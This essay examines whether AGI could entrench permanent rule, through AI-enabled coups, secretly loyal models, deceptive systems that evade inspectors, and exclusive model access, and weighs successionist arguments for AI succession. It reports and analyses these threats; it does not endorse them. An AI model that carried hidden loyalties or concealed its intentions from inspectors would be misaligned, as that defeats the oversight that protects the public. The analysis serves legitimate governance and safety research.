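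Caplan, by contrast, had told the same podcast that if Stalin had become immortal, there was an 80% chance he would still be ruling Russia. That implies a risk of losing power of about 0.3% a year over the 65 years from Stalin's death in 1953 to the interview. For a ruler who lasts 16 years on average, a constant risk would be about 6% a year, and the chance of lasting 65 years would be about 1.5%. Sandberg finds that the risk actually starts high and then falls as dictators get rid of their competitors, so Stalin was probably much safer than average by 1953, but for Caplan to be right, Stalin's yearly risk must have been nearly twenty times lower than that 6%.

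Sandberg and Caplan could both be right about what they measured. Sandberg's figure is an average that includes many rulers who never had a firm hold on power. A cure for ageing would matter most for rulers like Stalin and Mao, who kept power until they died. If one dictator in a hundred could keep power for centuries if he did not age, that would be enough for a lasting regime, but records of rulers who all aged would barely show it. Sandberg also measured how long leaders stay in office, whereas Caplan is interested in how long an ideology lasts, and a coup can replace a leader without changing the official doctrine.

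Ageing may also matter more to dictators now than it used to. The political scientist Jacob Nyrup reports in *The Case Against Eternal Life* that dictators' average age has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while the average for democratic leaders has stayed at about 55. A cure for ageing would help a 65-year-old ruler more than it would have helped the younger rulers who make up much of the historical record.

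Sandberg's finding is less reassuring if AGI replaces the ruler's associates as well as curing ageing. The people who overthrow dictators can do so because the dictator needs them to command troops and run the secret police. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman distinguish coups that a regime's essential supporters launch or allow from uprisings that succeed even though those supporters resist. AGIs aligned with the regime's goals would eliminate such coups, and overwhelming force would make such uprisings implausible. In Karnofsky's extreme example, the subjects are digital people in a virtual environment, and whoever controlled the server could program the environment to reset if anything important changed. Of the four causes, AGI could reduce revolt the most, provided that the AGIs are loyal.

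New technology has changed values by changing which ways of life succeed and how ideas spread. Farming brought people together in larger groups and favoured hierarchy over equality, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect such changes to stop once people have invented every major technology. They argue that even before then, a new invention could help rival values win only if the rivals were already roughly as strong as the regime.

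The end of invention could also make a regime or its values less likely to last. Guive Assadi of the Centre for the Governance of AI argues in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that rapid technological change now protects many uncompetitive practices, because conditions change before competition can eliminate them. If technology stopped advancing while several powers still competed, competition would have time to eliminate these practices. A doctrine that made its followers slightly weaker might survive decades of upheaval and then disappear during a long period of stability.

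Of the things that end regimes, foreign intervention is the one AGI does least to prevent. Nazi Germany, which Hitler said would last a thousand years, fell after twelve because it lost a war, and the Aztec empire was about a century old when the Spanish and their local allies conquered it. Foreign countries can also change a regime without invading. Japan had almost completely suppressed guns until an American fleet arrived in 1853 and gave its government a reason to rearm. According to Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because people in other countries were obviously richer and happier.

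Caplan sees a dilemma here for totalitarian states. If they let future leaders learn from freer countries, those leaders may lose their faith, but if they don't, they fall dangerously behind their rivals. A world government would escape the dilemma because there would be no better society to compare it with and no rival to keep up with. In a passage that Assadi quotes, Caplan adds that such a government could stagnate safely, and that "Avoid all change" is an easier rule to follow than avoiding only the changes that threaten the regime. But in a 2008 Econlib post, he gave only a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government would arise in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand more.

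### Could anyone end the competition?

Karnofsky reaches a similar conclusion about his own argument. He thinks technology could greatly reduce most sources of change, including death, the replacement of one generation by the next, natural disasters, and the difficulty of monitoring a large society. Military competition is the exception, since governments with advanced technology could still attack one another. Karnofsky suggests that this competition might end if one power gained a decisive lead, if the powers agreed to divide the galaxy, or if settlements in space were much easier to defend than to attack. He is unsure whether any of these will happen.

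Hanson objects most to the idea of a decisive lead. He says it is easy to imagine a world of competing immortals, and that until recently biologists thought individual bacteria, which compete fiercely, were immortal. So a ruler with undying AGIs would still have to defeat everyone else. He thinks the only scenario MacAskill offers that could come close to this is "foom", in which a single AI improves itself so quickly that it overtakes all of humanity, and he doubts this will happen.

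The case for permanence doesn't require foom, the rapid self-improvement of an AI. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suppose instead that most of the world's powers agree to create the dominant institution. Assadi thinks a slower acceleration in one country's growth might also be enough. The industrial revolution took Britain from about 1% of world output to about 15%, and he suggests that a similar acceleration could take a country with 15% today to perhaps 95%. That seems too high. Britain's output grew about 17-fold relative to the rest of the world's, and the same relative growth would take a country from 15% to about 75%. Its output would then be about three times that of all its rivals combined, but economic dominance might not be enough for conquest. Assadi points out that North Korea has about a twentieth of South Korea's output but influence far out of proportion to its economy, because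 it has nuclear weapons and can shell Seoul.

A treaty would avoid the need for conquest, but each side would have to trust whatever enforced it. Assadi describes a 2015 programming contest whose entrants had to write inspection software for an imaginary nuclear disarmament treaty that looked sound to expert readers but hid a way to cheat. The winning program changed how much of the measurement data the software examined, so that an object containing very little fissile material would pass as a warhead. A country could have claimed credit for dismantling fakes while keeping its real weapons. Rivals who built an AGI together to police a permanent peace would have to rule out similar tricks in a far more complicated system.

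Strong defences would make trust unnecessary. Assadi gives the example of the hunter-gatherers of the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean. Farming peoples displaced hunter-gatherers from good land on the major continents, but for a long time they had no ships that could reach the islands, so distance protected the islanders' way of life without any government or treaty. Most of the islanders lost that protection once navigation improved, so a defensive advantage lasts only until someone invents a way round it.

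If none of these things stops competition, the result is what Assadi calls an evolutionary future, in which competition pushes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. His main historical example is the rise of farming. Early farmers were hungrier and sicker than hunter-gatherers, but their land fed more people, so they tended to win fights over territory, and farming spread without anyone deciding that humanity should adopt it. Similarly, digital minds that copied and modified themselves might evolve to care about little except work, or settlers in space might evolve to care only about claiming more of it.

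Assadi turns this into a lower bound on the probability of an evolutionary future. The bound is the chance that there will be no world government, times the chance that, without one, there will be no strong coordination between powers, times the chance that, without either, defence will have no strong advantage. This assumes that an evolutionary future is inevitable when all three are missing, and the chance of human extinction or an AI takeover beforehand would reduce the result. Someone who thinks each of these three safeguards has an even chance of appearing should give an evolutionary future a probability of at least 12.5%. To get the bound below 1%, they would have to be about 79% confident in each. Even then the true probability could be higher, since a world government might choose not to interfere, or might rule for a million years and then break up.

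In an evolutionary future, no ruler could make a particular doctrine permanent. If digital minds became the main decision-makers, such a future could also end human hegemony in the second sense, the rule of humans over more capable minds. This is the strongest objection to permanent human rule, but evolution may itself produce a permanent order that nobody intended. Assadi thinks the most competitive practices might dominate indefinitely once technology stopped advancing. Karnofsky likewise distinguishes a future of predictable competition, in which hard-working and aggressive beings fill the galaxy, from one that stays truly open.

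A permanent order may also become more likely over time. Karnofsky observes that a society that rejects lock-in can change its mind later, whereas a government that wants lock-in might need only a few years to make it irreversible. If the world had a 0.1% chance each year of entering a permanent state, it would have about a 63% chance of doing so within a thousand years and a more than 99% chance within five thousand. This reasoning assumes that there are states the world cannot leave, which the sceptics deny.

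Even a regime that conquered the whole Earth might eventually meet someone stronger. Hanson expects competition from expanding alien civilisations in roughly a billion years and concludes that "forever just isn't at issue here". Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman make the same exception for aliens. But a billion years is about 200,000 times as long as recorded history, so such a distant threat would make no practical difference to anyone living under the regime.

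### Learning and moral agreement

Even a regime without rivals would need AGIs that could learn about the world without their goals changing. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman note that people's goals change with age, hunger and social pressure, probably because such changes were useful to our ancestors. Developers who understood how training shapes an AGI's goals might be able to leave these tendencies out. Assadi is more cautious about how well AGIs will understand themselves. He writes that if they are much larger versions of today's machine-learning systems, their code may be hardly easier for them to understand or modify at will than human brains are for humans.

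Deciding what counts as drift is also a philosophical problem. Suppose a doctrine promises to protect the nation's workers, and a century later AGIs do all the work. Copies of the original AGI study the new economy and conclude that the AGIs are now the workers. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman would give an uninformed copy an honest summary of this conclusion and ask whether it broke a rule that the copy never wanted broken. But the uninformed copy might object only because it had not learned what persuaded the others. The test would then detect a disagreement without showing who had understood the doctrine correctly. A regime that feared drift could side with the uninformed copy every time, which would keep its doctrine stable even if that copy was wrong.

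The other open question is whether societies that reflected seriously on their values would end up agreeing. Assadi gives three reasons why they might. Many moral disagreements may be disagreements about facts, which better social science could settle. There may be moral truths that anyone can discover, like the laws of physics. Even without such truths, people might reach similar conclusions if they all thought their values through in an ideal way. The last reason is the weakest, since people may start from values too different to converge, or disagree about what ideal reflection involves.

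A tyrant could prevent people from converging on the same view by forbidding the inquiry that would lead them to it. Hanson doubts that expert deliberation has changed values much so far. So even if reflection would eventually bring everyone to agree, force or competition might determine which values prevail first.

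## The case that a state or a small group could capture AGI

A few people could take command of AGI for themselves, without the agreement that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suppose, in which most of the world's powers set up a lasting regime. This would be human hegemony in the first sense, the rule of a few people over everyone else, and it would be a grave danger even if the new rulers lasted only twenty years.

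### Why rulers have always needed other people

Even a dictator needs other people to carry out orders, such as arresting the opposition. Davidson and colleagues start from this dependence. Soldiers, officials and workers each hold part of a state's power, and any of them can refuse to cooperate. In 1973 Richard Nixon's attorney general and deputy attorney general both left office rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The next official in line dismissed the prosecutor, but the refusals helped turn the public against Nixon, who resigned the following year.

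A small group can seize power by force. Sixty troops deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out Ghana's 1981 coup. Both coups succeeded because other forces did not intervene. A plotter therefore has to persuade a few soldiers to act and many others to stand aside, and any officer he approaches might report him. Coups succeeded more than 200 times between 1950 and 2010, but rarely in mature democracies, where soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their comrades to be loyal too.

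A ruler with AI that could do the work of soldiers and officials would not need to persuade them. He would have little to fear from strikes and could even replace the allies who had helped him.

A government might also gradually stop depending on its citizens, without a coup. Countries that rely on oil revenue often have less accountable governments, since their rulers don't need a prosperous population to tax. Davidson and colleagues expect a similar effect if most of a state's revenue comes from taxing a few AI companies.

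### How many AI workers one project could run

All this assumes AI that outperforms the best human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computer systems, and that can control robots well enough to replace soldiers and labourers. In their April 2025 report, Davidson and colleagues thought this would require far more capable systems than any that existed then, but considered it plausible within five or ten years.

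By one estimate, the largest AI company could run between 1 million and 10 billion AI workers at once by 2030. The estimate starts from a projection by the research group Epoch AI that such a company will have computing power equal to about 100 million Nvidia H100 chips. Each chip can perform 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. If the company gets useful work from 40% of that capacity, the total is about 10²³ operations per second. Estimates of the human brain's computing power range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second, and dividing the total by these figures gives the two ends of the range.

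The crucial assumption is that AI will do as much with each operation as a brain does. Davidson and colleagues favour the upper end of the range, partly because they expect AI to become more efficient than the brain once it can improve its own design. An AI can also work all 8,760 hours in a year, while the average American worker works about 1,800, so they estimate that the AIs would be equivalent to a human workforce of 5 million to 50 billion.

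About 20 million people, counted as full-time workers, do research and development worldwide. The company would therefore have between a quarter as many researchers as the whole world has now and 2,500 times as many. That range is too wide to show that one company could out-research everyone else. But even at the low end, 5 million workers who never resign or talk to journalists would give their employer an unusual amount of power.

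### Whom the systems obey

The owner of such a workforce could use it to take over only if it obeyed him. Davidson and colleagues don't expect AI systems to be slavishly loyal to institutional leaders by default, since there will be pressure to make them follow the law. They worry that leaders will weaken this requirement for reasons that sound sensible. In one of their examples, a company replaces its senior engineers with an AI that follows any legal instruction. Some staff want it to refuse unethical instructions too, but managers object that this would make it less productive. The managers win, so the AI will do any legal work it is given, including work that could later make a coup possible.

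It is also hard to specify what an AI should do when legitimate authorities disagree. An official who receives contradictory orders from a president and a court can consult colleagues, read the news and judge who is acting in good faith. An AI may know much less, and the person giving the orders may control what it is told. An AI that always obeys can be used in a coup, but if it refuses whenever it thinks an order is illegal, the armed forces have to trust its reading of the constitution, which they may be reluctant to do.

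Some AI systems might have secret loyalties. Davidson and colleagues think an executive of a leading AI company is most likely to benefit, especially if the company has already replaced its human developers with AI. If secretly loyal systems helped design their successors, they could pass on that loyalty, eventually to systems the company sold to the government.

Researchers have already trained models to hide their intentions from users, though Davidson and colleagues described this deception in 2025 as basic and easy to discover. They accept that detection methods will improve too, but they worry that inspectors may have weaker AI than the company they are inspecting, or may not see enough of how it trained its models.

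A leader could also gain a decisive advantage by having much better AI than everyone else. Companies use their models internally for months before releasing them, and they may never release those most useful for hacking or designing weapons. As the models grow more dangerous, fewer employees may be allowed to use them. A chief executive could claim an exemption from these limits on grounds of productivity, and a head of state on grounds of national security. Many researchers now need access to the best models to improve them, but once AI does the research, a company could deny access to almost all its staff without slowing its work.

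### A president's path and a chief executive's

Several of Davidson and colleagues' examples together suggest that a head of state could reach a coup by small steps. Tension with a foreign rival leads the armed forces to buy robots to replace human soldiers. The president argues that the robots must obey him because he is commander-in-chief, and fear of falling behind the rival cuts the debate short. The robots' makers train them to follow both the law and the president, without settling which takes priority.

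Nobody needs to be planning a coup at this stage. Later, when the legislature blocks the president's programme, he asks an AI adviser, which only he can use, to write a legal argument for martial law. The argument rests on a loophole that human officers would dismiss but the robots accept. He doesn't need the whole army if he has enough robots to hold the capital while everyone else hesitates.

In another example, a chief executive who has no army starts by building economic power. The company's AI takes over the development of new AI, then replaces the rest of the employees and invents years' worth of technology in months. The company earns and raises trillions of dollars, which it spends on factories and general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break it up as a monopoly, the chief executive has the factories make an army of tiny drones, which disable the leadership of the armed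 forces and the government.

In this scenario, the government would have had time to act, since nobody could hide an industrial empire of that size. But antitrust cases often take years, and American law allows a monopoly that has not behaved anti-competitively. The company could also use its wealth to delay the government further. Davidson and colleagues think it less plausible that a chief executive would set out from the start to build a secret army, because discovery would be so dangerous. The more worrying case is an executive who acquires, for ordinary commercial reasons, the means to seize power and then faces losing the company.

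They don't estimate how many presidents or executives would attempt any of this. They suggest that most plausible plotters start with much more modest aims, and that some leaders might consider seizing power only once they saw a clear opportunity.

### From one country to the world

A successful coup would give its leaders control of one country. Davidson and colleagues think the effect on the rest of the world would depend on whether that country leads in AI, as the United States does and as China might in future. If it does, its new rulers might prevent other countries from building powerful AI, or develop weapons that change the military balance as much as nuclear weapons did. They might also outgrow the rest of the world economically, or be the first to capture large amounts of solar energy in space.

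There is much less argument for this step than for the coup itself. It requires a very large lead, and foreign governments would have strong reasons to resist while they still could. As Assadi's example of North Korea suggests, economic superiority alone would not be enough. If the coup leaders controlled only their own country, outsiders could stop them from making their rule permanent, unless, as Davidson and colleagues note, the major powers had signed lasting treaties not to interfere with one another.

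### How states already shape what models say

No government has captured an AGI, but the two leading AI powers already have rules about the ideology of language models. China requires public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and technical documents turn this broad principle into instructions for developers. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, from the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, lists more than 30 risks, including widely recognized ones such as biased algorithms and leaks of personal information. It also includes guidelines on how models should answer questions about China's political system and history. A national standard on the same subject, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025.

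Guidelines on particular answers affect a model more directly than a general appeal to socialist values, because a developer can train and test the model against them. Such guidelines are still censorship of a consumer product. They influence what hundreds of millions of people read, but they don't give any official an AI that could arrest those people.

The American rules work through government purchasing. President Trump's July 2025 order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), tells federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and act as "neutral, nonpartisan tools", without favouring ideological dogmas. It calls "diversity, equity, and inclusion" one of the most pervasive and destructive of these dogmas. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) reports that Trump also publicly urged American companies to reject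 "poisonous Marxism in our technology".

The order also says the government should hesitate to regulate how private companies' models work. Developers can sell the public a model with any political slant. They can also sell the government a model that makes ideological judgements, provided users ask for those judgements or can readily see them. In December 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told agencies how to apply the order in their contracts. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) requires agencies to ask sellers for documents such as a summary of the model and its usage policy, and to give users a way to report biased answers. Agencies may also ask for the results of tests for political bias, but should avoid demanding the model itself where practicable. The guidance lapses after two years unless OMB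 extends it. By May 2026 the Department of Energy had applied it to its own contracts through *Acquisition Letter No. AL-2026-05* (2026).

Read literally, the demand for neutrality would make capture harder, because it would forbid a developer from secretly building a governing party's doctrine into the models that civil servants use. Davidson and colleagues likewise want government AI not to serve partisan interests. But agencies that answer to the president decide whether a model is neutral, and he has already named in his order the ideology he most wants removed. The guidance also exempts national security systems, which would matter most in a coup, though it encourages agencies to apply the principles there where they can.

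### Whom the models serve

In 2026 the US defence department and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disputed who may limit a military's use of AI. Anthropic had worked for the department since 2024 on two conditions, which ASIS International's *Legal Report* describes. The department could not use Anthropic's technology for fully autonomous lethal weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered changes to the terms of all the department's AI contracts. The department then demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. It said it had no plans for either use Anthropic had ruled out, but it would not accept limits beyond those in American law.

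Anthropic refused, and on 4 March the department formally declared it a supply chain risk to national security. Brianna Rosen, in a commentary for the University of Oxford, calls this an unprecedented move against an American company. Hegseth also announced that the department would stop using Anthropic's products within six months, though Rosen notes reports that the department was relying heavily on Claude in its war with Iran.

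The two sides disagreed about what the penalty covered. According to the technology site Built In, Hegseth had posted that no company doing business with the military could have "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 5 March that the department's letter restricted only the use of Claude as a direct part of defence contracts, and that the company would go to court.

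A judge blocked the designation in August, according to Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic*. But the ruling left the Pentagon free to change suppliers, and a government lawyer said the Pentagon intended to finish phasing out Claude by 30 September. The ruling also did not settle Anthropic's separate case against another designation, which rested on a different law.

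This was a long way from a coup, since the department was asking for lawful uses and a court ruled against it. The dispute matters to the case for capture because a supplier that refuses certain uses is a check on the state, a little like an officer who refuses certain orders. The government tried to punish the refusal and could also get round it, since Elon Musk's company xAI had already agreed to let the military use its Grok model in classified systems for all lawful purposes. But a supplier's veto is also a kind of private power, because it lets an unelected chief executive overrule an elected government on lawful military uses of AI.

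The Pentagon is also reorganising the forces that would use autonomous weapons. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. Peniston (2026), in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*, described it as the military's 12th combatant command, a headquarters that directs forces from several services. Vincent (2026) reported for DefenseScoop, in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, that under a memo of 30 November the Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and wants the command to begin operating by 1 October.

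The Autonomous Warfare Command would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. This would concentrate authority over unmanned weapons, but the command would still be a human organisation. Its mission, according to the memo, is to build and sustain large numbers of affordable unmanned systems. The memo also orders work on military careers in robotics, which would make little sense if the aim were to do without soldiers. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each service will also have its own component command.

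A new combatant command also needs authorisation from Congress. Under the memo, if Congress does not provide it, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Hegseth can delegate only powers he already has, so this would not replace a statute. But it could let a department in a hurry go ahead with part of a plan while Congress is still considering it, which is one of the ways Davidson and colleagues expect autonomous forces to be introduced without proper safeguards.

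### Who gets the strongest model

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. The UK's AI Security Institute found in tests that it could discover and exploit software flaws on its own and carry out multi-stage attacks. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations, including Apple, Amazon's cloud division and the bank JPMorgan Chase, so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their own systems before attackers had a similar tool.

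The restriction protected people who had never heard of Mythos. The bank's customers are safer if it repairs a flaw before criminals can find it, and a government whose ministries run on Amazon's servers is safer if Amazon does the same. Someone plotting to disable a country's communications would also have fewer flaws to exploit.

But the restriction also let a private company decide which organisations could defend themselves first. A hospital or a small country outside the programme had no right to be included and no one to appeal to. Anthropic's own staff could use a hacking tool that almost nobody else had, which is exclusive access even if no one abused it. Releasing Mythos to everyone would have removed the imbalance but also armed criminals, because the hacking ability that made access valuable also made it dangerous to share.

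It was a mild example. Google was among the partners, so at least one rival AI developer had the model too. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. In Davidson and colleagues' worst case, someone uses such a tool to seize control of an army's autonomous weapons, but no country yet has an army that consists mostly of those. The exclusivity was also brief. On 9 June, Anthropic released a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, June 2026).

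### Rival laboratories, cautious armies, courts and voters

Competition between AI companies is probably the best reason to doubt that anyone could capture AGI. If several have similar systems, each can help the government inspect the others' models, and none can easily overpower everyone else. Davidson and colleagues agree that the risk would be much higher with a single leading project. But they expect the number of leading projects to fall, because training costs are rising about 2.5-fold a year and because the first company to automate AI research may extend its lead. A government might also merge the companies for security reasons, as a US congressional commission proposed when it called for a "Manhattan Project" for AI.

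The record so far is less clear. One database of the most expensive models lists four groups between 2000 and 2020 and more than twenty afterwards. But by April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever held the top score on a well-known test of difficult science questions. Having several companies also restrains a head of state less than it restrains a chief executive. A president who cannot get what he wants from one supplier can go to another, as the Pentagon did, or use emergency powers against all of them.

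Followers could keep matching a leader's older models without ever catching up. The computing power needed to reach a given level of performance falls by about two-thirds each year, which could shorten the lead of even a developer with no close rivals. After two years, a competitor could match an old model with about a ninth of the original computation, but the cost of a new leading model would have risen about sixfold.

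A two-month delay like the one between Mythos and its public successor is fairly harmless when AI is advancing at an ordinary pace. But Davidson gives a 40% chance that, once AI fully automates AI research, better software alone will produce three years' worth of progress in four months. At that speed, a two-month lead would equal about eighteen months of progress at today's pace. To close the gap, a rival that copied the leader's model would also need the chips to run millions of copies.

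Armies have reason to be wary of machines that might malfunction or turn against them. Davidson and colleagues describe four ways to seize power with military AI, and three of them require the armed forces to have deployed autonomous systems widely. In those three, the president commands the systems, a developer has given them a secret loyalty, or an outsider hacks them. An army that kept humans in its fighting units would therefore block all three, leaving only the fourth, in which someone secretly builds a new force. The counter-argument is that caution tends to give way in a crisis. A general who believes that a foreign rival is about to deploy millions of autonomous drones may think a domestic coup is the less likely danger. A plotter would also need only part of the army to be automated, as long as the rest did not intervene.

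Courts and elections provide another defence. The Anthropic case is evidence that courts still work, because a judge ruled for the company against the most powerful military in the world. But the ruling took about five months, and by then the department had nearly finished replacing Anthropic's products. Elections can reverse a slide away from democracy. Davidson and colleagues list Poland among the fairly mature democracies where leaders have weakened the checks on their power, but Polish voters removed the governing party in 2023.

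They reply that AI could help a leader win elections as well as evade courts. A president with sole use of an exceptionally good AI political strategist might win by landslides and never need to cancel an election. Cheap AI labour would also let a government use powers it already has but lacks the staff to exercise fully, such as auditing every opponent or prosecuting them for minor offences. No one knows how far AI will surpass human campaigners and lawyers, and opponents with comparable AI could resist.

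Judges and voters depend on other people too. A court has no soldiers of its own and relies on officials and police officers to carry out its rulings. If AI systems replaced these people, a ruling against the president would take effect only if the systems' developers had trained them to obey the court over the president.

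## Would permanent human rule over AI be a loss or a safeguard?

Suppose no faction ever captures AGI, and a freely elected world government keeps command of every AI, shares the benefits fairly, and forbids anyone to build a mind that could replace it. This would be human hegemony only in the second sense, over more capable minds and not over other people. Many people would consider this the best outcome available. Others think it would waste most of the future's potential value, because the most valuable minds would never exist, or would exist only as servants.

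People who hold this view favour succession by AI or other posthuman minds, so critics call them successionists. An argument for succession can easily prove less than it seems to. Even if more capable minds ought to exist, they might have no right to rule, and even if they ought to rule, humans might still have the right to keep living alongside them.

### The case for a successor

The roboticist Hans Moravec, author of *Mind Children* (1988), is less alarmed than many people by the prospect of machines succeeding us. Jan Kulveit, the lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, quotes him in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* as saying that this is because he regards future machines as our progeny, "ourselves in more potent form". Moravec assumes that an heir doesn't have to share our genes. Parents who adopt a child and teach her their language and their trade think of her as carrying on the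 family, and machines that carried on human knowledge might likewise carry on humanity. But an adopted child can feel joy and pain, as her parents can, and nobody knows whether a machine that had learned everything we know would feel anything.

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, helped found reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns from rewards. In *The future of AI*, a talk summary, he suggests viewing AI as "the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe" and meeting it with courage and pride. But inevitability is a poor reason to welcome anything, since a disaster can be inevitable too. Kulveit disputes that the outcome is settled. Humanity isn't good at acting together now, but it could get better, and a civilisation able to coordinate could choose which technologies to develop.

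Sutton's argument from fairness is better. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports his view that it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves. The argument depends on AIs having interests of their own. If they do, the elected world government in the example is a tyranny from their point of view, however well it treats its human citizens. The argument also supports freedom for AIs more directly than it supports their rule, since people can free AIs without putting them in charge.

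Sutton also told an audience in Singapore that many calls for safety are really calls for centralised control, and that the central authorities might abuse their power and become authoritarian, NUS News reports. He would rather see many humans and AIs cooperate without a central authority. Even someone who cares only about people has reason to take this objection seriously. A government strong enough to stop everyone on Earth from building a more capable mind would also be strong enough to control people in many other ways, so securing human rule over AI could help a few people to rule the rest.

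Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, has done the most to turn succession into a programme. He wants people to build a "worthy successor". His definition, which appears in TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans*, is a being that surpasses the whole of humanity in ability, intelligence, power to survive and "(subsequently)" moral value. The word "subsequently" makes moral value a consequence of ability. Few people reason this way about one another. A brilliant surgeon has no greater right to live than a patient who is less intelligent and in worse health.

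Faggella has another argument that avoids this difficulty. He made it at a symposium he organised in New York in September 2025, which Sigal Samuel describes in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). Faggella said that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and that humanity is a torch that carries its flame. If AI could carry the flame further, and experience bliss that we can't imagine, he sees no reason to stop it. Most people think that a human life can contain more of value than a mouse's, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if the scale ended exactly at us. On this argument, a successor matters because of what it experiences, so an intelligent machine that experienced nothing would not be a worthy successor.

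### Hanson on AIs as descendants

Robin Hanson's argument does not require AIs to be better than people. He made it in a reply to a paper by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, and a later post, *2012 Robin Hanson comment on “Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import”*, reprints the reply in full. Muehlhauser and Salamon feared that machines superior to us in every practical ability would destroy what we value unless someone had programmed them to preserve it. Hanson replaces "machines" with "descendants" in their warning and finds that it makes just as much sense.

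Hanson points to three long-term trends: humanity's power has grown, that growth has sped up, and values have changed faster whenever power grew faster. Faster change means people live alongside younger generations who are more powerful than they are and whose values they dislike. Someone born in 1940 may have grandchildren who reject much of what she was taught about sex and religion. If a century of change took ten years, she might feel just as distant from a ten-year-old. Hanson concludes that it hardly matters whether the descendants are machines or biological humans.

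Muehlhauser and Salamon wanted the world to slow down until someone had worked out how to give machines stable and desirable goals. Hanson compares this to political totalitarianism, which controls institutions in detail to prevent unwanted political change and will give up economic growth to do it. What he calls "value totalitarians" would control everything that affects values and would give up growth in ability. He doubts this would work, because either every team that builds AI would have to choose approved values or the first team to succeed would have to stop all the others, and he is wary of anyone having that much power. He still thinks the idea is worth considering as a response to conflict between generations.

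The post that reprints Hanson's reply also answers it. Calling a computer virus our descendant wouldn't give it a child's claims on us, so Hanson needs to show that AGIs would resemble descendants in the ways that matter. His comparison with brainwashing is also flawed, because parents who brainwash a child override a mind that already exists, while developers who design an AGI have to give it some goals. An unfriendly AGI would be as much the product of their choices as a friendly one.

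### Carlsmith's answer

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith replies more fully to Hanson in his essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*. Hanson accuses people who fear AI of "othering" it, or treating difference as a threat. Carlsmith answers that some differences are threats. If Bob likes murdering people and you don't, you may reasonably try to keep Bob from gaining power. He adds that the people most worried about AI are generally willing to care about the welfare of digital minds and don't mind that these minds would run on silicon.

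Much of the dispute is therefore about facts. Hanson expects AIs to turn out roughly like people, because developers will design them for human jobs and laws will restrain them as they restrain us. Carlsmith thinks Hanson is too quick to conclude that AIs designed for human jobs will share human values. He also doubts that the law would protect people once AIs held most of the military power. Fear of the police may keep a bank clerk with no conscience from robbing the vault, but it wouldn't restrain an AI that ran the police. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay defends Hanson on a related point, arguing that AIs might never unite against humans, just as clever people have never allied against everyone else, even though they might win.

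Hanson also claims that even without AI, future humans will have values very different from ours. Carlsmith thinks Hanson may be exaggerating but still finds the claim uncomfortable. If our descendants' values would drift until the world they made was worthless by our standards, that seems to be a reason to steer their values more, whereas Hanson uses it as a reason to be more relaxed about AI.

Hanson's followers might answer that we are glad the ancient Greeks did not fix our values for us. Carlsmith says this proves nothing, because almost any creature is glad that its makers did not create something else in its place. Beings who wanted to fill the universe with suffering would be glad that we had left the future alone. He asks instead whether the Greeks themselves would be glad if they understood what had happened since. On one traditional view, they would. Aristotle defended slavery,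 but on that view good arguments would have persuaded him that it was wrong, so protecting it for ever would have been a mistake by his own standards.

Hanson can't rely on this comforting story, because he thinks competition and economic change altered our values far more than reasoning did. If so, our world might horrify Aristotle even after long reflection, and our descendants' world might likewise horrify us. Carlsmith asks why anyone should welcome that. He thinks we may try to prevent a worthless future but should leave room for moral progress, which rules out making today's particular values permanent. He is still somewhat uneasy about steering what future people will want, and he thinks anyone working on alignment should be too. This unease is a better argument against the elected world government than the charge of totalitarianism. That government would be protecting its citizens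 if it banned more capable minds to prevent deaths, but banning them so that nobody ever disagrees with its values would mean giving up on learning.

### Growing without being replaced

Transhumanists, who want people to use technology to go beyond their present biological limits, hold a position between permanent human rule and succession. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* is mostly about preventing human extinction, but he also writes that preserving humanity for ever as it is now may "squander our legacy". Ord objects to humanity never changing, and someone can share that objection while wanting every person alive today to survive and have a say in what comes next. *The Tech Giants Whose GOAL Is Human Extinction*, an article in the conservative American magazine *The New American*, misreads the line by quoting it as evidence of a plan to supplant us with a new species.

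Nick Bostrom has a similar outlook. He hopes that superintelligence will help "Earth-originating intelligent life" to flourish, a phrase that covers more than humans. He has also classed permanent stagnation as a form of existential catastrophe. By this standard, the elected world government would fail if it kept its people much as they are today for a billion years, even if they were safe and happy throughout.

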